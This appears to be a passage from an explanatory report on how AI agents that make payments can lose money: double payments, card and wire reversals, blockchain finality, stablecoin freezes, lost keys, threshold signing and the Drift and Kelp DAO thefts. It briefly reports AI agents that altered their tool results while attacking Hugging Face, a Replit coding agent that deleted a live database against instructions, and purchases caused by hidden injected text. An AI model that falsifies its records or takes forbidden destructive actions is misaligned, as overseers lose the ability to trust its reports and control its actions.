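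Agents may pay twice even when nobody is trying to cheat them. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) reports that 20.3% of the x402 settlements in its production data failed. An agent that retries a failed payment should send the same reference code, called an idempotency key, so the seller can recognize the repeat. In the paper's simulation, agents retried 70% of failed payments and reused the key in only 35% of those retries, so they paid twice in the other 65%. On these assumptions, agents would pay twice for about nine in every hundred purchases.

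That estimate is rough because the production data came from only six agents, one of which made more than four-fifths of the payments. Srivastava and Paul also work for a company that sells protection against such losses. Their software found almost all of the double payments, which suggests that such errors are among the easiest to catch. It found only 3% of overcharges by genuine sellers, because honest prices varied by similar amounts.

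### When a payment becomes final

A payer who notices a mistake can sometimes cancel the payment before it is complete. Once it is final, the payer needs help from a bank, a token issuer, a court or the recipient.

| Payment | Before it is final | Afterwards | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The merchant can cancel the sale | The cardholder can dispute the charge for months | The agent's own bad choice may not be grounds for a dispute |
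| Bank wire | The sender can cancel until the receiving bank accepts it | Banks can ask for the money back; a court can order its return | The recipient may refuse or may have spent the money |
| Stablecoin | The keyholder may be able to replace a pending transfer within seconds | The issuer can freeze the tokens | The recipient may exchange them first |
| Bitcoin or ether | The keyholder may be able to replace a pending transfer | Only the new keyholder can send the coins back | Nobody else has the power to move them |

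### Disputing a card payment

Card payments are the easiest to undo, because the merchant has agreed to accept disputes as a condition of taking cards. A dispute usually goes like this:

1. The cardholder reports the charge to the bank that issued the card.
2. The issuer gives the cardholder a temporary credit and uses the card network to take the amount back from the merchant's bank.
3. The merchant's bank charges the merchant, who can accept the loss or send evidence, such as proof of delivery.
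4. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides.

American law gives credit cardholders 60 days from the relevant statement to report a billing error, such as a wrong amount or goods that never arrived. Card networks' rules often allow about 120 days. The law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50.

A principal could dispute a charge if a merchant billed an agent twice or failed to deliver. If the agent ordered the wrong product, the merchant has done nothing wrong, so the principal has to rely on the merchant's returns policy.

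Manipulation is a harder case. Under US rules, use of a credit card is unauthorized only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A bank can argue that a principal who gave an agent the card also gave it that authority, much like someone who lends a card to a relative who then overspends. It is unsettled whether that argument works when a stranger's hidden text caused the purchase.

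AP2's signed records should make some disputes easier to resolve, because they can show what information each party received. But they don't help when the agent buys something the user did not approve, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of global banks warned that purchases by agents could outpace consumer protections.

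A principal also needs evidence that does not depend on the agent's word. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, the agents had altered the results their tools returned. Those agents were behaving unusually badly, but a bank or merchant would still have good reason to prefer a log the agent could not edit.

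### Bank wires and Citibank's $900 million mistake

A wire transfer moves money between banks, usually within a day and often within minutes. On Fedwire, the main American system for large payments, a transfer is final once the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank. Under American wire transfer law, the sender can cancel an order until the receiving bank accepts it, and after that only if the bank agrees. The sender's bank can still send a recall message, but this is only a request, and the recipient's bank will often ask its customer for permission before returning anything.

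Wrong account numbers are a particular danger. If the name and number on a payment order identify different people, the recipient's bank may generally rely on the number unless it knows about the mismatch. An agent that copies a supplier's name correctly but gets one digit of the account number wrong could pay a stranger.

In most legal systems, someone who receives a payment by mistake has to return it, even if the payment is final. There are exceptions, and Citibank spent two years in court over one of them.

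On August 11, 2020, Citibank, which handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. The bank's software would pay out the principal unless staff entered an internal account in three fields, and they filled in only one. Three people approved the payment, all believing the principal would stay inside the bank.

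Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million. They relied on a New York rule that lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a real debt if the creditor did not know about the mistake. In February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman ruled for the lenders. The payments matched what Revlon owed them to the penny, and he found that they had honestly believed Revlon was repaying the loan early.

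The federal appeals court in New York reversed this decision in September 2022, for two reasons. The loan was not due until 2023, so the lenders had no right to the money yet. They also had enough warning signs to make a reasonable investor ask questions. Revlon was in serious financial trouble, its loan was trading far below face value, and it had given no notice of early repayment. The remaining lenders then had to return the money, more than two years after the mistake.

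An agent's principal could use the same law. If an agent owes a supplier $500 today and pays $5,000, the supplier has no claim to the extra $4,500 and should have to return it. If the agent pays the correct $500 from the wrong account, the supplier can probably keep it, because the debt was real and due. Citibank had the advantage of knowing who all the recipients were, and they were investment firms with plenty of money that were subject to American courts.

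Few of the conditions that make a mistaken payment recoverable hold when an agent pays a stranger. In 2021 the exchange Crypto.com sent an Australian customer about A$10.5 million instead of a A$100 refund, after an employee typed an account number into the field for the amount. The company took seven months to notice. By then the customer had spent some of the money on a house, and the company had to go to court to recover the money.

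Courts can apply the law of mistake to blockchain payments too, by ordering the recipient to return the assets or pay their value. Pash might have had a claim for everything beyond the $300 that his agent meant to give. He would first have had to identify Treasure David, and then persuade a court to value the tokens. They had sold for about $40,000, and a lawsuit could easily have cost more than that.

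### Why nobody can recall bitcoin or ether

After an agent signs a blockchain transfer, the transfer waits until one of the computers that maintain the ledger includes it in a block, a batch of transactions. During the wait, the keyholder can often replace the transfer by signing a conflicting transaction with a higher fee. On Ethereum the wait is usually only a few seconds, which is too short for a person to react but might be long enough for software that rechecks payments.

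Once a transfer is in a block, each later block makes it harder to reverse. Bitcoin users have traditionally waited for six blocks, about an hour, before relying on a large payment. Ethereum normally finalizes a transfer in about 13 minutes. To reverse it after that, attackers would have to break the network's rules and lose at least a third of all the ether put up as a guarantee by validators, the operators who confirm blocks.

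Bitcoin and ether also have no issuer, and the software that records their balances has no command for an administrator to freeze or move someone's coins. Undoing a transfer without the recipient's help requires persuading the people who run the network to adopt software with a different version of the ledger.

In July 2016, most Ethereum users adopted a change that reversed the theft of about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. The change moved the stolen ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. A minority refused and kept the old ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Ethereum has not reversed later thefts this way, including the one at Bybit.

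Smaller networks can act faster because fewer operators have to agree. In May 2025, validators of the Sui blockchain froze about $160 million by refusing to process transfers from a thief's addresses, and later voted to return the money. Networks are unlikely to intervene this way for one agent's mistaken payment.

### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

Stablecoins travel on the same blockchains, but each one is a smart contract that the issuer controls. The usual procedure for freezing and replacing tokens is as follows:

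1. The victim, the police or a court gives the issuer the address that received the tokens and evidence of what happened.
2. The issuer checks where the tokens are now and decides whether to act.
3. The issuer signs a transaction that adds the address to a blocklist inside the token's contract.
4. From then on, the contract rejects any transfer to or from that address. The holder still has a working key and still sees the balance, but cannot move those tokens.
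5. If the issuer later decides or has to return the money, it can destroy the frozen tokens and create the same number at the victim's address. The total supply and the reserves behind it stay the same.

Not every stablecoin contract lets the issuer destroy frozen tokens. Tether's original USDT contract on Ethereum included a command for this. USDC's contract originally lacked one, though Circle can change it. The GENIUS Act requires American issuers to have the technical means to freeze or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order.

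Freezing works only while the tokens are still at an address the issuer can identify. A recipient can exchange USDC for ether on an automated exchange in one transaction, and an honest buyer may then hold the USDC. If an issuer needs several staff to sign a freeze, a holder watching the blockchain may see the first signature and move the tokens before the last one. Even after the Binance theft, when the issuers acted quickly, more than half the money escaped.

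The procedure is also meant mainly for cases involving crime and sanctions. If an issuer froze tokens whenever a payer complained, it would have to judge thousands of commercial disputes, and dishonest buyers could use complaints to stop sellers from spending money they had earned. If an agent overpays a supplier by $300, the issuer will probably tell the agent's principal to ask the supplier for the money back.

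Neither LOBSTAR nor DRB had an issuer like Circle, with reserves and a compliance department. Usually, nobody can freeze joke tokens of this kind.

### What reversible payments would cost the recipient

Several designs would give blockchain payers a right to reverse a payment. Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford University proposed reversible versions of Ethereum's token standards in 2022. A victim would have a short time to request a freeze. A panel of judges would decide whether to grant the freeze, then hear both sides and either return the tokens to the victim or release them. If the thief had already passed the tokens on, the contract would trace them and freeze matching amounts at later addresses.

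Circle's researchers published a more limited design in 2025. The buyer's payment waits in a smart contract for an agreed period, and an arbiter can release it to the seller or refund it to the buyer. The arbiter cannot send it anywhere else, so a dishonest arbiter could decide a case wrongly but could not take the money.

Waiting would cost an ordinary shop little. Suppose a seller takes $10,000 a day and has to wait three days for each payment. It always has $30,000 outstanding, and if it borrows that amount at 8% a year, it pays $2,400 in annual interest, which is less than 0.1% of its $3.65 million in annual sales.

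False claims would probably cost more. A shop can ask for its goods back, but a buyer who has received data through x402 can keep a copy and still demand a refund. If 2% of buyers did so successfully, the seller would have to raise its prices by about 2%, which honest buyers would also pay. Examining each claim could cost even more. Srivastava and Paul found a median payment of $0.007 and calculated that one human review costs 143 times as much.

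A right to trace tokens through later owners would also affect people who had no part in the original deal. A shop that accepted reversible tokens for a laptop could lose them if the customer had stolen them. Careful sellers would refuse recently transferred tokens or accept them only at a discount, and a stablecoin is much less useful if some units are worth less than others.

A reversal period would affect agents sooner than people, because agents may pass money on within seconds. Suppose an agent pays a research service, which immediately pays a data supplier, which pays for computing time. If the first payment can be reversed for three days, the research service must either wait to pay the supplier or risk its own money. If three companies in a row each waited three days, a job that now takes seconds would take more than a week.

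A delay on the payer's side would burden honest recipients less if it applied only to unusual payments. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had delayed every transfer above $1,000 by a day, Pash could have canceled the gift before it left, and Treasure David would have lost nothing that the agent meant to give him. The rule would also delay an urgent $5,000 payment to a supplier, but the principal could exempt suppliers it already knows.

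Instead of reversing a payment, a system can compensate the user. In the system that Hua and colleagues built, the company that provides an agent makes specific promises, such as never paying more than a certain amount, and places a deposit in a smart contract. The system keeps a signed record of the agent's actions. A user who believes the agent has broken a promise files a claim with a small bond, and the provider has three days to produce the record. An independent verifier then checks it against the promise. If the agent broke the promise, or if the record is missing or altered, the user receives a fixed sum from the deposit, and the recipient of the original payment keeps the money.

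In tests on three collections of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the agents recorded users' permissions in a form software could check. It wrongly reported violations at a rate of about 7%. The payout may not match the loss, and the system covers only rules the provider wrote down in advance. It also needs a provider who is separate from the victim. Pash built and ran Lobstar Wilde himself, so any deposit would have been his own money.

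## Lost keys and wallets nobody can open

If the only copy of a private key is lost, nobody can move the money it controls, because the network accepts a transfer only with a signature from that key. The balance stays publicly visible on the blockchain. When an agent pays the wrong person, by contrast, the recipient can still send the money back.

Software can easily calculate an address from a private key, but reversing the calculation is practically impossible. According to *Bitcoin Burn Addresses* (El Khatib and Legout, 2025), a computer testing a million keys a second would need about 792,000 years to find one whose address matched a chosen pattern of 11 characters. A typical address is about three times as long as that pattern.

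Losing a key doesn't change the ledger. Software that checks the balance still finds the full amount, so a principal may learn of the loss only when a payment fails. Nobody has gained anything that a court could order them to return. A thief, by contrast, has to move the coins, so the victim can see where they went and an issuer or exchange may freeze them.

Stablecoins are a partial exception, because some issuers can destroy the stranded tokens and create new ones at another address. But people usually prove that they own an address by signing a message with its key, which an owner who has lost the key can't do. A customer who loses the login to an exchange is better off, since the exchange can check their identity and issue a new login, as long as it still has its own keys.

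### How much bitcoin has disappeared

Estimates of lost bitcoin vary widely because a lost coin looks like one whose owner is saving it. Roberts and Rapp (2017), in *Nearly 4 Million Bitcoins Lost Forever, New Study Says*, reported that the tracing company Chainalysis estimated the loss at between 2.78 million and 3.79 million bitcoins, out of the 21 million that will ever exist.

River, an American bitcoin company, estimates that people who kept their own keys have lost about 1.6 million coins. According to CryptoSlate, River assigned wallets a probability of loss based on how long they had been inactive. River's *Navigating Bitcoin Storage* gives a headline figure of more than 3 million, which also includes coins that exchanges lost, some of them to hackers. The stolen coins are lost to their owners, but the thieves can still spend them.

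Inactivity is weak evidence that coins are lost. Roberts (2024) reported in *Old Bitcoin wallets keep waking up* that a wallet became active in April 2024 after nearly 14 years. Glassnode, a blockchain data company, combines several tests because no single test can prove that a coin is lost. Its lower estimates count only coins with strong evidence of loss, such as rewards that early miners never spent, while its upper estimates count all coins that have not moved for many years, including those held by long-term investors.

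El Khatib and Legout looked for losses they could establish from the ledger by searching for burn addresses, which people make up, often from readable words, without ever having a key. Of the 1.28 billion Bitcoin addresses used up to April 2024, about 43 million had never sent a coin. They trained a small neural network to pick out suspicious ones and checked its choices by eye. The 7,905 burn addresses they confirmed held 3,197.61 bitcoin, about one five-hundredth of River's estimate. Three addresses held over 99% of this, and people had sent coins to the largest ones deliberately, for example to create new tokens.

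All the larger estimates rely on years of inactivity, so they would miss an agent that lost its key last month.

### Prime Trust and the old deposit address

Prime Trust, a Nevada custodian that served other cryptocurrency companies, held more than $3.8 billion at its peak. According to *In re Prime Core Technologies Inc* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware), the company created several cold wallets in March 2018, including the 98f Wallet. It began moving its coins to a new system in 2019, believed it had finished by early 2020, and wanted customers to stop using the old wallets.

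In January 2021, Prime gave some customers the old deposit addresses by mistake. Their deposits arrived normally, because receiving coins doesn't require a key. That December, a customer asked to withdraw a large amount of ether, and Prime did not have enough in its new system. Staff found the rest in the 98f Wallet and discovered that they could not open it.

According to 404 Media's *The Wallet Event*, which draws on a court filing by Prime's interim chief executive, anyone approving a transfer needed a hand-held device. As a backup, Prime had etched the recovery phrases, lists of words from which software can rebuild a key, into steel, but it could no longer find the steel.

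Prime spent $76.4 million over several months buying ether for customers who wanted to withdraw, allegedly with other customers' money. In August 2023, after a large fall in the price of ether, the contents of the lost wallet were worth $38.9 million. That was about 1% of Prime's peak holdings, but the loss left the company short of the capital Nevada required. A court put Prime into receivership, and it filed for bankruptcy on August 14. In the filing, Prime also blamed poor control of spending, so the lost wallet was probably not the only cause.

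Prime could have found the problem by sending a few dollars out of the wallet before giving anyone its address. Principals should run the same test on an agent's wallet and repeat it after every software change. An agent that moves spare cash each night to an address saved in its memory could easily keep doing so for months after someone had thrown away the key to that address.

People also send cryptocurrency to the wrong address. A draft from Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the public collection of suggested changes to Ethereum, describes a project that published the wrong address on its website in January 2018. Within about 60 blocks, 328 users had sent 501 ether to that address. *CLUE* (2020), a study of locked cryptocurrency, found that users also send money to destroyed smart contracts.

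### QuadrigaCX and a false explanation

In January 2019 the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX announced that its chief executive, Gerald Cotten, had died in India the month before. Many people concluded that the keys to customers' coins had been lost when he died. The exchange stopped operating within weeks, owing money to more than 76,000 clients.

Most of the coins were gone before Cotten died. According to the Ontario Securities Commission's *QuadrigaCX*, a ten-month review by the regulator's staff, he had opened accounts under false names, credited them with money that did not exist and traded with his own customers. When prices moved against him, he covered the losses with other customers' deposits. These losses made up about C$115 million of the C$169 million that clients lost. He lost another C$28 million of their assets trading on other exchanges, and spent millions on himself. No court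 or tribunal has tested these findings, since Cotten is dead and Quadriga is bankrupt.

Quadriga did have some coins it could not reach. The Block's *Over $1 billion of ether has been lost forever* lists 60,000 ether that the exchange lost to a faulty contract. In February 2019, after Cotten's death, the exchange's staff accidentally sent about 103 bitcoin to cold wallets that nobody could open.

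A company that claims to have lost a key should be able to name the address, and anyone can then check whether the coins are still there. If they left before the supposed loss, the explanation is false. If they are still there, the company may be telling the truth, or it may still have the key and be waiting to use it. A principal who relies on someone else to run an agent should therefore keep an independent list of the agent's addresses so that they can make this check.

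### Working keys and a broken wallet at Parity

In November 2017, hundreds of Ethereum wallets stopped working even though their owners still had every key. The software company Parity Technologies had designed these wallets for groups that wanted several people to approve each transfer. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* (2017) explains that each wallet was a small smart contract that relied on a single shared library contract for functions such as sending ether.

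Parity had put the library on the blockchain in July without setting its owner. A user called devops199 took ownership and ran the library's self-destruct command. The wallets could not switch to another library, so their ether was stuck. A GitHub user had pointed out the omission in August, but Parity had not acted.

Fortune (2017) reported early estimates of the frozen ether's value ranging from $150 million to $280 million. Finance Magnates counted 587 affected users, and CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune* gives the exact amount as 513,774.16 ether. That is about four-fifths of the 636,000 ether that Conor Grogan of Coinbase later identified as lost through typing errors, mistakes and faulty contracts. Grogan's count excludes ether whose owners lost their keys.

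EIP-999, a 2018 proposal, would have restored the library by changing Ethereum itself. Supporters pointed out that the owners were obvious and the change was simple. Opponents did not want the network to rescue one company's customers, particularly after the DAO reversal had split Ethereum in two. The network never adopted EIP-999, and a broader proposal for a standard way to recover lost ether has stagnated.

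This exact failure should not happen on Ethereum again, because in March 2024 the self-destruct command stopped deleting contracts created in earlier transactions. But thousands of smart accounts can still depend on the same code. A provider can make that code replaceable so it can fix faults, but whoever controls replacements can then also take the money, as the thieves did at Bybit.

### How an agent could lose its key

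There is no well-documented case of an AI agent permanently losing the only key to a large balance. But people and companies have lost keys in some of the ways an agent could, and agents are exposed to these failures because operators restart, copy and replace software so often.

The best-documented way to lose a key is to delete the server that holds it. In July 2011 the operator of Bitomat, a Polish bitcoin exchange, changed the settings of its rented Amazon server. The change wiped the server, including the only copy of the exchange's keys, and about 17,000 bitcoin became inaccessible. Many agents run in containers, isolated packages of software that an operator can create and delete within seconds. If an agent creates a wallet and saves the key inside its container, deleting the container also deletes the key unless the operator has arranged permanent storage. An agent with permission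 to delete files could also delete its own key. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to change nothing, although the company later restored it.

After a restart, the agent Lobstar Wilde forgot about its tokens but could still sign transactions, so it had not lost its key. An agent could lose its key in the same way if the key existed only in its conversation history. Keeping a key there is also unsafe because the agent might repeat it to a stranger.

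An enclave can encrypt its secrets so that only the same processor, and often only the same program, can decrypt them. The processor identifies the program by a fingerprint of its code, and changing one line produces a different fingerprint. An operator who installs a security update without first transferring the key may find that the new version cannot read it. Enclave makers document this behavior, which also keeps altered software from reading the key. A large loss of an agent's money this way is so far only a possibility. The developer can reduce the risk by letting several approved versions share the key, but then whoever approves versions could approve one that steals the money.

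Losing an account at a cloud provider has caused outages. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, along with the copies UniSuper kept in a second location. UniSuper recovered because it also had backups at another company, but its members could not use their online accounts for about a week. An agent's principal might have no such backup, and could also lose access after a missed payment or a suspected breach of the provider's rules.

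AI companies regularly retire old models, but this alone shouldn't lock a wallet, because the key is normally kept in separate software that the principal can connect to a newer model. The wallet could lock if it were tied to the old model, for instance through a smart account that accepts approvals only from that model's service. No known loss has happened this way.

### Splitting a key into shares

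Backing up a key protects against loss but creates more copies for thieves to steal. Threshold signing reduces both risks, and Algithami links its growing use to the fact that a single stolen key gives full control.

For example, a key of 7 can be split into three shares using a secret step, chosen at random, of 5. The first holder gets 7 + 5 = 12, the second gets 7 + 10 = 17 and the third gets 7 + 15 = 22. Any two of them can work out the step and then the key. A holder who knows only the 12 can't, because a key of 4 and a step of 8 would fit equally well. Real systems use numbers about 77 digits long that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

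In threshold signing, each holder uses a share of the key to calculate part of a signature. Software combines the parts, without assembling the key, into a signature that the blockchain verifies like any other. The holders can also create the shares jointly, so the whole key never exists anywhere. If one share is lost, the other two holders can issue a new set for the same address.

Suppose that over a year each share has a 5% chance of being lost and a 2% chance of being stolen, independently of the others. With two of three shares needed, access is lost only if at least two shares are:

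3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

A thief also needs at least two:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.00118, or about 0.1%.

The alternatives below use the same assumptions.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing access | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One key, no backup | 5% | 2% |
| Three full copies of the key | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Both of two shares needed | 9.8% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three shares needed | 0.7% | 0.1% |
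| All three shares needed | 14.3% | 0.0008% |

Circle's agent wallets need both of two key shares to sign a transaction. Without a backup or another means of recovery, this design protects very well against theft but is almost twice as likely as a single key to leave the owner locked out.

The two-of-three figures depend heavily on shares being lost or stolen independently. Suppose the principal keeps one share and leaves two with the same provider, and that anything that destroys or exposes one of the provider's shares also affects the other. The principal can't open the wallet if the provider loses its shares, and a thief who takes them can open it without the principal's share. The chances return to 5% and 2%, the same as with one key.

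Three companies holding key shares might also be linked in less obvious ways, such as by renting servers from the same cloud provider. If there is a 1% chance that one event there destroys all three shares, the chance of losing access rises from 0.7% to 1.7%. An administrator who can reset the passwords for all three services is a similar weakness.

Even specialists disagree about who should back up the keys. In 2021 StakeHound, a company that invested ether for clients, sued Fireblocks, which sells wallet security, over lost keys to 38,178 ether, then worth about $75 million. StakeHound alleged that Fireblocks had failed to protect and back up the keys. Fireblocks denied responsibility and said the keys had been outside its platform.

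### Recovery by named people

A smart account can also replace a lost key, because the contract determines which key it accepts. The owner chooses people or companies, usually called guardians, who can appoint a new one. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The principal names five guardians in the smart account and requires three to agree.
2. When the key is lost, three guardians sign a request to replace it.
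3. The contract waits, perhaps for two days, and anyone with the old key can cancel the request.
4. If nobody cancels, the contract accepts the new key. The money stays at the same address.

If each guardian has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance that fewer than three can respond is about 0.9%. The waiting period protects the owner from dishonest guardians, but it also gives a thief with the old key time to cancel the recovery. Some designs therefore let guardians freeze the account immediately.

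An agent's wallet should not have only other agents as guardians. A thief could send the same false story about a lost key to several agents running on the same model, and all of them might believe it. People can be fooled too, but a finance director who calls a colleague before signing is harder to deceive with one message. Guardians can also leave the company or lose their own keys, so the principal needs to test them from time to time.

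None of this would have helped Parity's customers, who had enough people with working keys. Nor does any of this work for a plain address, because the key that created it controls it permanently.

### Moving to new signatures

Most blockchain wallets use elliptic-curve signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could forge. Researchers have known this for decades, but nobody has publicly shown such a computer. In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published its first standards to resist quantum attacks, including two for signatures. Its draft report *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (November 2024) proposes disallowing elliptic-curve signatures after 2035.

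Blockchains that rely on elliptic-curve signatures will probably have to replace them too, although NIST's deadline would not bind them. Owners would then have to move their money or update their wallets. The deadline doesn't mean that anyone can now empty a bitcoin wallet by forging its signature.

The owner of a plain address would create a new one under the new system, then sign a transfer to it with the old key. The owner of a smart account might keep the same address and change how it checks signatures, if the contract allows it. Both methods need someone who can still sign. A wallet with a lost key would stay under the old system, and so might one belonging to an abandoned agent, even if the key still works. An enclave that runs only its original program could also be unable to make the change, even with a working key.

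Blockworks suggests that hunting for old wallets with quantum computers might one day become a competitive market, so coins that seem lost today could go to whoever cracks their wallets first. An agent's wallet is more exposed than some dormant ones because agents send payments often, and sending a payment usually reveals the public key an attacker would start from.

Networks could also set a deadline for moving coins out of old-style addresses. In 2025 Jameson Lopp and other Bitcoin developers proposed first blocking new payments to these addresses and later rejecting old signatures. This would stop thieves from taking abandoned coins, but it would also lock out owners who were slow to act, such as a principal who had forgotten about an agent with a small balance.

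A principal who moves an agent's money in time still needs to keep the old key safe. Customers and other agents may have saved the old address and could keep paying into it, as Prime Trust's customers did, until they update their records.

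## Failures of token issuers, lending protocols and trading partners

An agent that holds its own key and never loses it can still lose money. A stablecoin in its wallet can lose value if the issuer doesn't have enough reserves to back it. An agent that lends its tokens through a smart contract depends on the people who can change that contract. An agent that pays before the other side delivers may get nothing.

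### How redemption holds a stablecoin's price

A stablecoin stays close to a dollar because its issuer redeems tokens for dollars. When a business with an account at Circle sends in a million USDC, Circle destroys the tokens and pays out $1 million from its reserves. If the market price slips to 99 cents, a trader with such an account can buy a million tokens for $990,000, redeem them and keep $10,000. These purchases push the price back up.

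Most people who fund an agent have no account with the token's issuer, so they can't redeem tokens directly and have to sell them on an exchange. Traders there will pay a full dollar for a token only if they expect to be able to redeem it.

### USDC in March 2023

Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023. Late that evening, Circle disclosed that about $3.3 billion of USDC's roughly $40 billion in reserves was still at the bank. Circle had ordered transfers on Thursday, but they had not gone through. Federal insurance covered only $250,000 of the deposit.

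If Circle had recovered nothing from the bank and added no money of its own, each token would have been backed by about 92 cents. USDC still fell to around 88 cents on Saturday. Banks were shut for the weekend and Coinbase had stopped exchanging USDC for dollars until Monday, so sellers had to find buyers willing to take the risk.

Circle then promised to cover any shortfall from company funds, and the price recovered to the mid-90s in cents. On Sunday evening the US government announced that all the bank's depositors would have access to their full balances. Redemptions resumed on Monday, and USDC returned to about a dollar. Holders who had waited lost nothing, largely because of a government rescue that Circle could not have counted on.

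Switching to another stablecoin did not always help. DAI, issued by the lending project MakerDAO, fell to about 90 cents because USDC made up much of its backing. One trader rushing to sell exchanged about $2 million of stablecoin pool tokens for five cents' worth of USDT. The order set no minimum price, which let a trading bot take nearly all the difference. An agent could make the same mistake, but setting a minimum price on every order prevents it.

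Deciding when an agent should sell is harder. An agent told by its principal to sell any stablecoin that fell below 95 cents might have sold $10,000 of USDC near the bottom for $8,800, two days before the price recovered. The same rule would have saved most of the money in TerraUSD, a stablecoin backed mainly by a promise to exchange it for Luna. TerraUSD fell below 95 cents in May 2022 and was nearly worthless within days. On the first day, an agent could not have distinguished the two cases by price alone, but it could have done so by the issuer's reserves, which an agent can look up before it buys.

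### What the law requires of reserves

The GENIUS Act lists the reserves an American issuer may hold, mainly cash, deposits at insured banks, Treasury securities maturing within 93 days, overnight loans secured by Treasuries, and money market funds that invest in these assets. Issuers must publish what their reserves contain every month, have an accounting firm examine the report, and publish a redemption policy. With narrow exceptions, they may not pledge or reuse the reserves.

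Another weekend like the one in 2023 could still happen under the Act. An issuer may still keep far more than the insured amount at a bank, although regulators must write rules on how much it can concentrate at any one bank. Federal deposit insurance does not cover token holders. The EU's MiCA gives holders a right to redeem at face value at any time, but it also requires issuers of single-currency stablecoins to keep at least 30% of their reserves in bank deposits, which gives European holders more exposure to banks.

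### How a deposit becomes a claim on a program

An agent with idle stablecoins can earn interest through a lending protocol, a set of smart contracts that takes deposits and makes loans. A deposit usually works as follows:

1. The agent sends 1,000 USDC to the contract. The agent's key no longer controls those tokens.
2. The contract records a balance for the agent, often by issuing a receipt token.
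3. Borrowers take out the USDC after depositing other tokens worth more than the loan.
4. If a borrower's collateral loses too much value, the contract lets outsiders repay the loan and take the collateral at a discount.
5. When the agent wants its money back, it returns the receipt token, and the contract pays from whatever USDC nobody has borrowed.

A deposit receipt may be sound even when its holder cannot redeem it immediately. *USDS stakers drain Sky liquidity pool in 24 seconds* (Wise, 2026) describes a lending pool at Sky, formerly MakerDAO, that had almost nothing available to withdraw for weeks. On November 23, 2026, Sky's founder, Rune Christensen, repaid $3 million of his own borrowing, and other users withdrew it within 24 seconds. He still owed $77 million. An agent watching the pool had an advantage over a person that day, but any money it withdrew was no longer available to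 other depositors.

Depositors also rely on the protocol's administrators, who can often replace the code, accept new kinds of collateral or change the price source. Two thefts in April 2026, each of almost $300 million, began with people who had such access.

### Drift

Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain that offered perpetual futures, deposits and loans. On April 1, 2026, attackers stole most of the assets it held. In its first statement, reported by The Hacker News (2026), Drift said the attackers had taken over its Security Council's administrative powers without exploiting any flaw in its programs. Drift had also found no sign of stolen recovery phrases. DL News' *Drift to issue ‘recovery tokens’ in wake of $295m hack* explains that the attackers tricked administrators into approving bogus transactions.

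The method depended on a Solana feature called a durable nonce. A signed Solana transaction normally expires within a minute or two, but one with a durable nonce stays valid until someone submits it or the account's owner cancels it. The feature is useful when several signers are in different time zones, but it also let the attackers collect signatures in advance and use them later, when the signers had no reason to think about them.

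Early reports put the loss at $285 million, but Drift's later breakdown came to $295.7 million, including $71.4 million in USDC. The attackers converted nearly all the stolen assets to ether. Drift (2026) reported in its recovery plan that the attackers held about 130,259 ether and that Circle had frozen only about 3.36 million USDC.

Drift's depositors did not get their tokens back. Its loans and deposits all drew on one pool, so Drift decided to convert the remaining assets, about $3.8 million, into USDT and give each user one "recovery token" for every dollar lost. It planned to value losses at prices from shortly before the attack, which is more favorable to customers than FTX's method, which used prices depressed by its own collapse.

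A holder can redeem a recovery token once the pool exceeds $5 million. The redemption price is the pool's value divided by the number of tokens outstanding, or about 1.7 cents at $5 million. The pool is supposed to grow from Drift's trading revenue, up to $127.5 million from Tether and up to $20 million from other partners. Even if all of that reached depositors, it would cover only half the loss, and much of Tether's share consists of a revenue-linked credit line and loans to trading firms.

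*Drift Hacker Moves $61M in Ether Through Tornado Cash* (Stone, 2026) cites a report that the first payouts came to about one cent per dollar. This second-hand figure is close to what the formula gives. On October 20 the attackers sent about 25,700 ether through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins go, making it even less likely that funds will be recovered from them.

Redeeming a token early gives up any later payment on it, so an agent told to collect whatever its principal can claim might accept two cents and forfeit the rest. An agent that did nothing could also lose out, because Drift plans to destroy tokens that nobody claims in time. The principal should decide whether to wait, since the benefit of waiting depends on how much the relaunched exchange earns.

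The attackers did not touch Drift's insurance fund, which held about $20 million to cover traders' defaults. Drift first said it would return this money to the people who had put it in, but the later plan left open the possibility of a vote on adding it to the recovery pool instead.

Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, treats the theft as a failure to control people's access and approvals. Drift's planned changes mostly fit that view. It promised to use separate signing devices, stop using durable nonces and add a mandatory delay to important administrative actions. An agent that watches for pending changes could use the delay to withdraw its deposits before a bad change takes effect.

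### Kelp DAO and Aave

On April 18, attackers stole 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from Kelp DAO. Kelp issues rsETH to people who deposit ether with it to earn rewards. Holders can use the token on other blockchains through a bridge, which locks the original on Ethereum and issues a matching token on the other chain. The bridge releases the original when someone sends the matching token back.

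The contract on Ethereum can't see other blockchains. It relied on messages from LayerZero, whose system lets each application choose how many independent verifiers must confirm a message. Kelp's bridge required one, which LayerZero Labs ran itself. The incident report by LayerZero (2026) gives the sequence:

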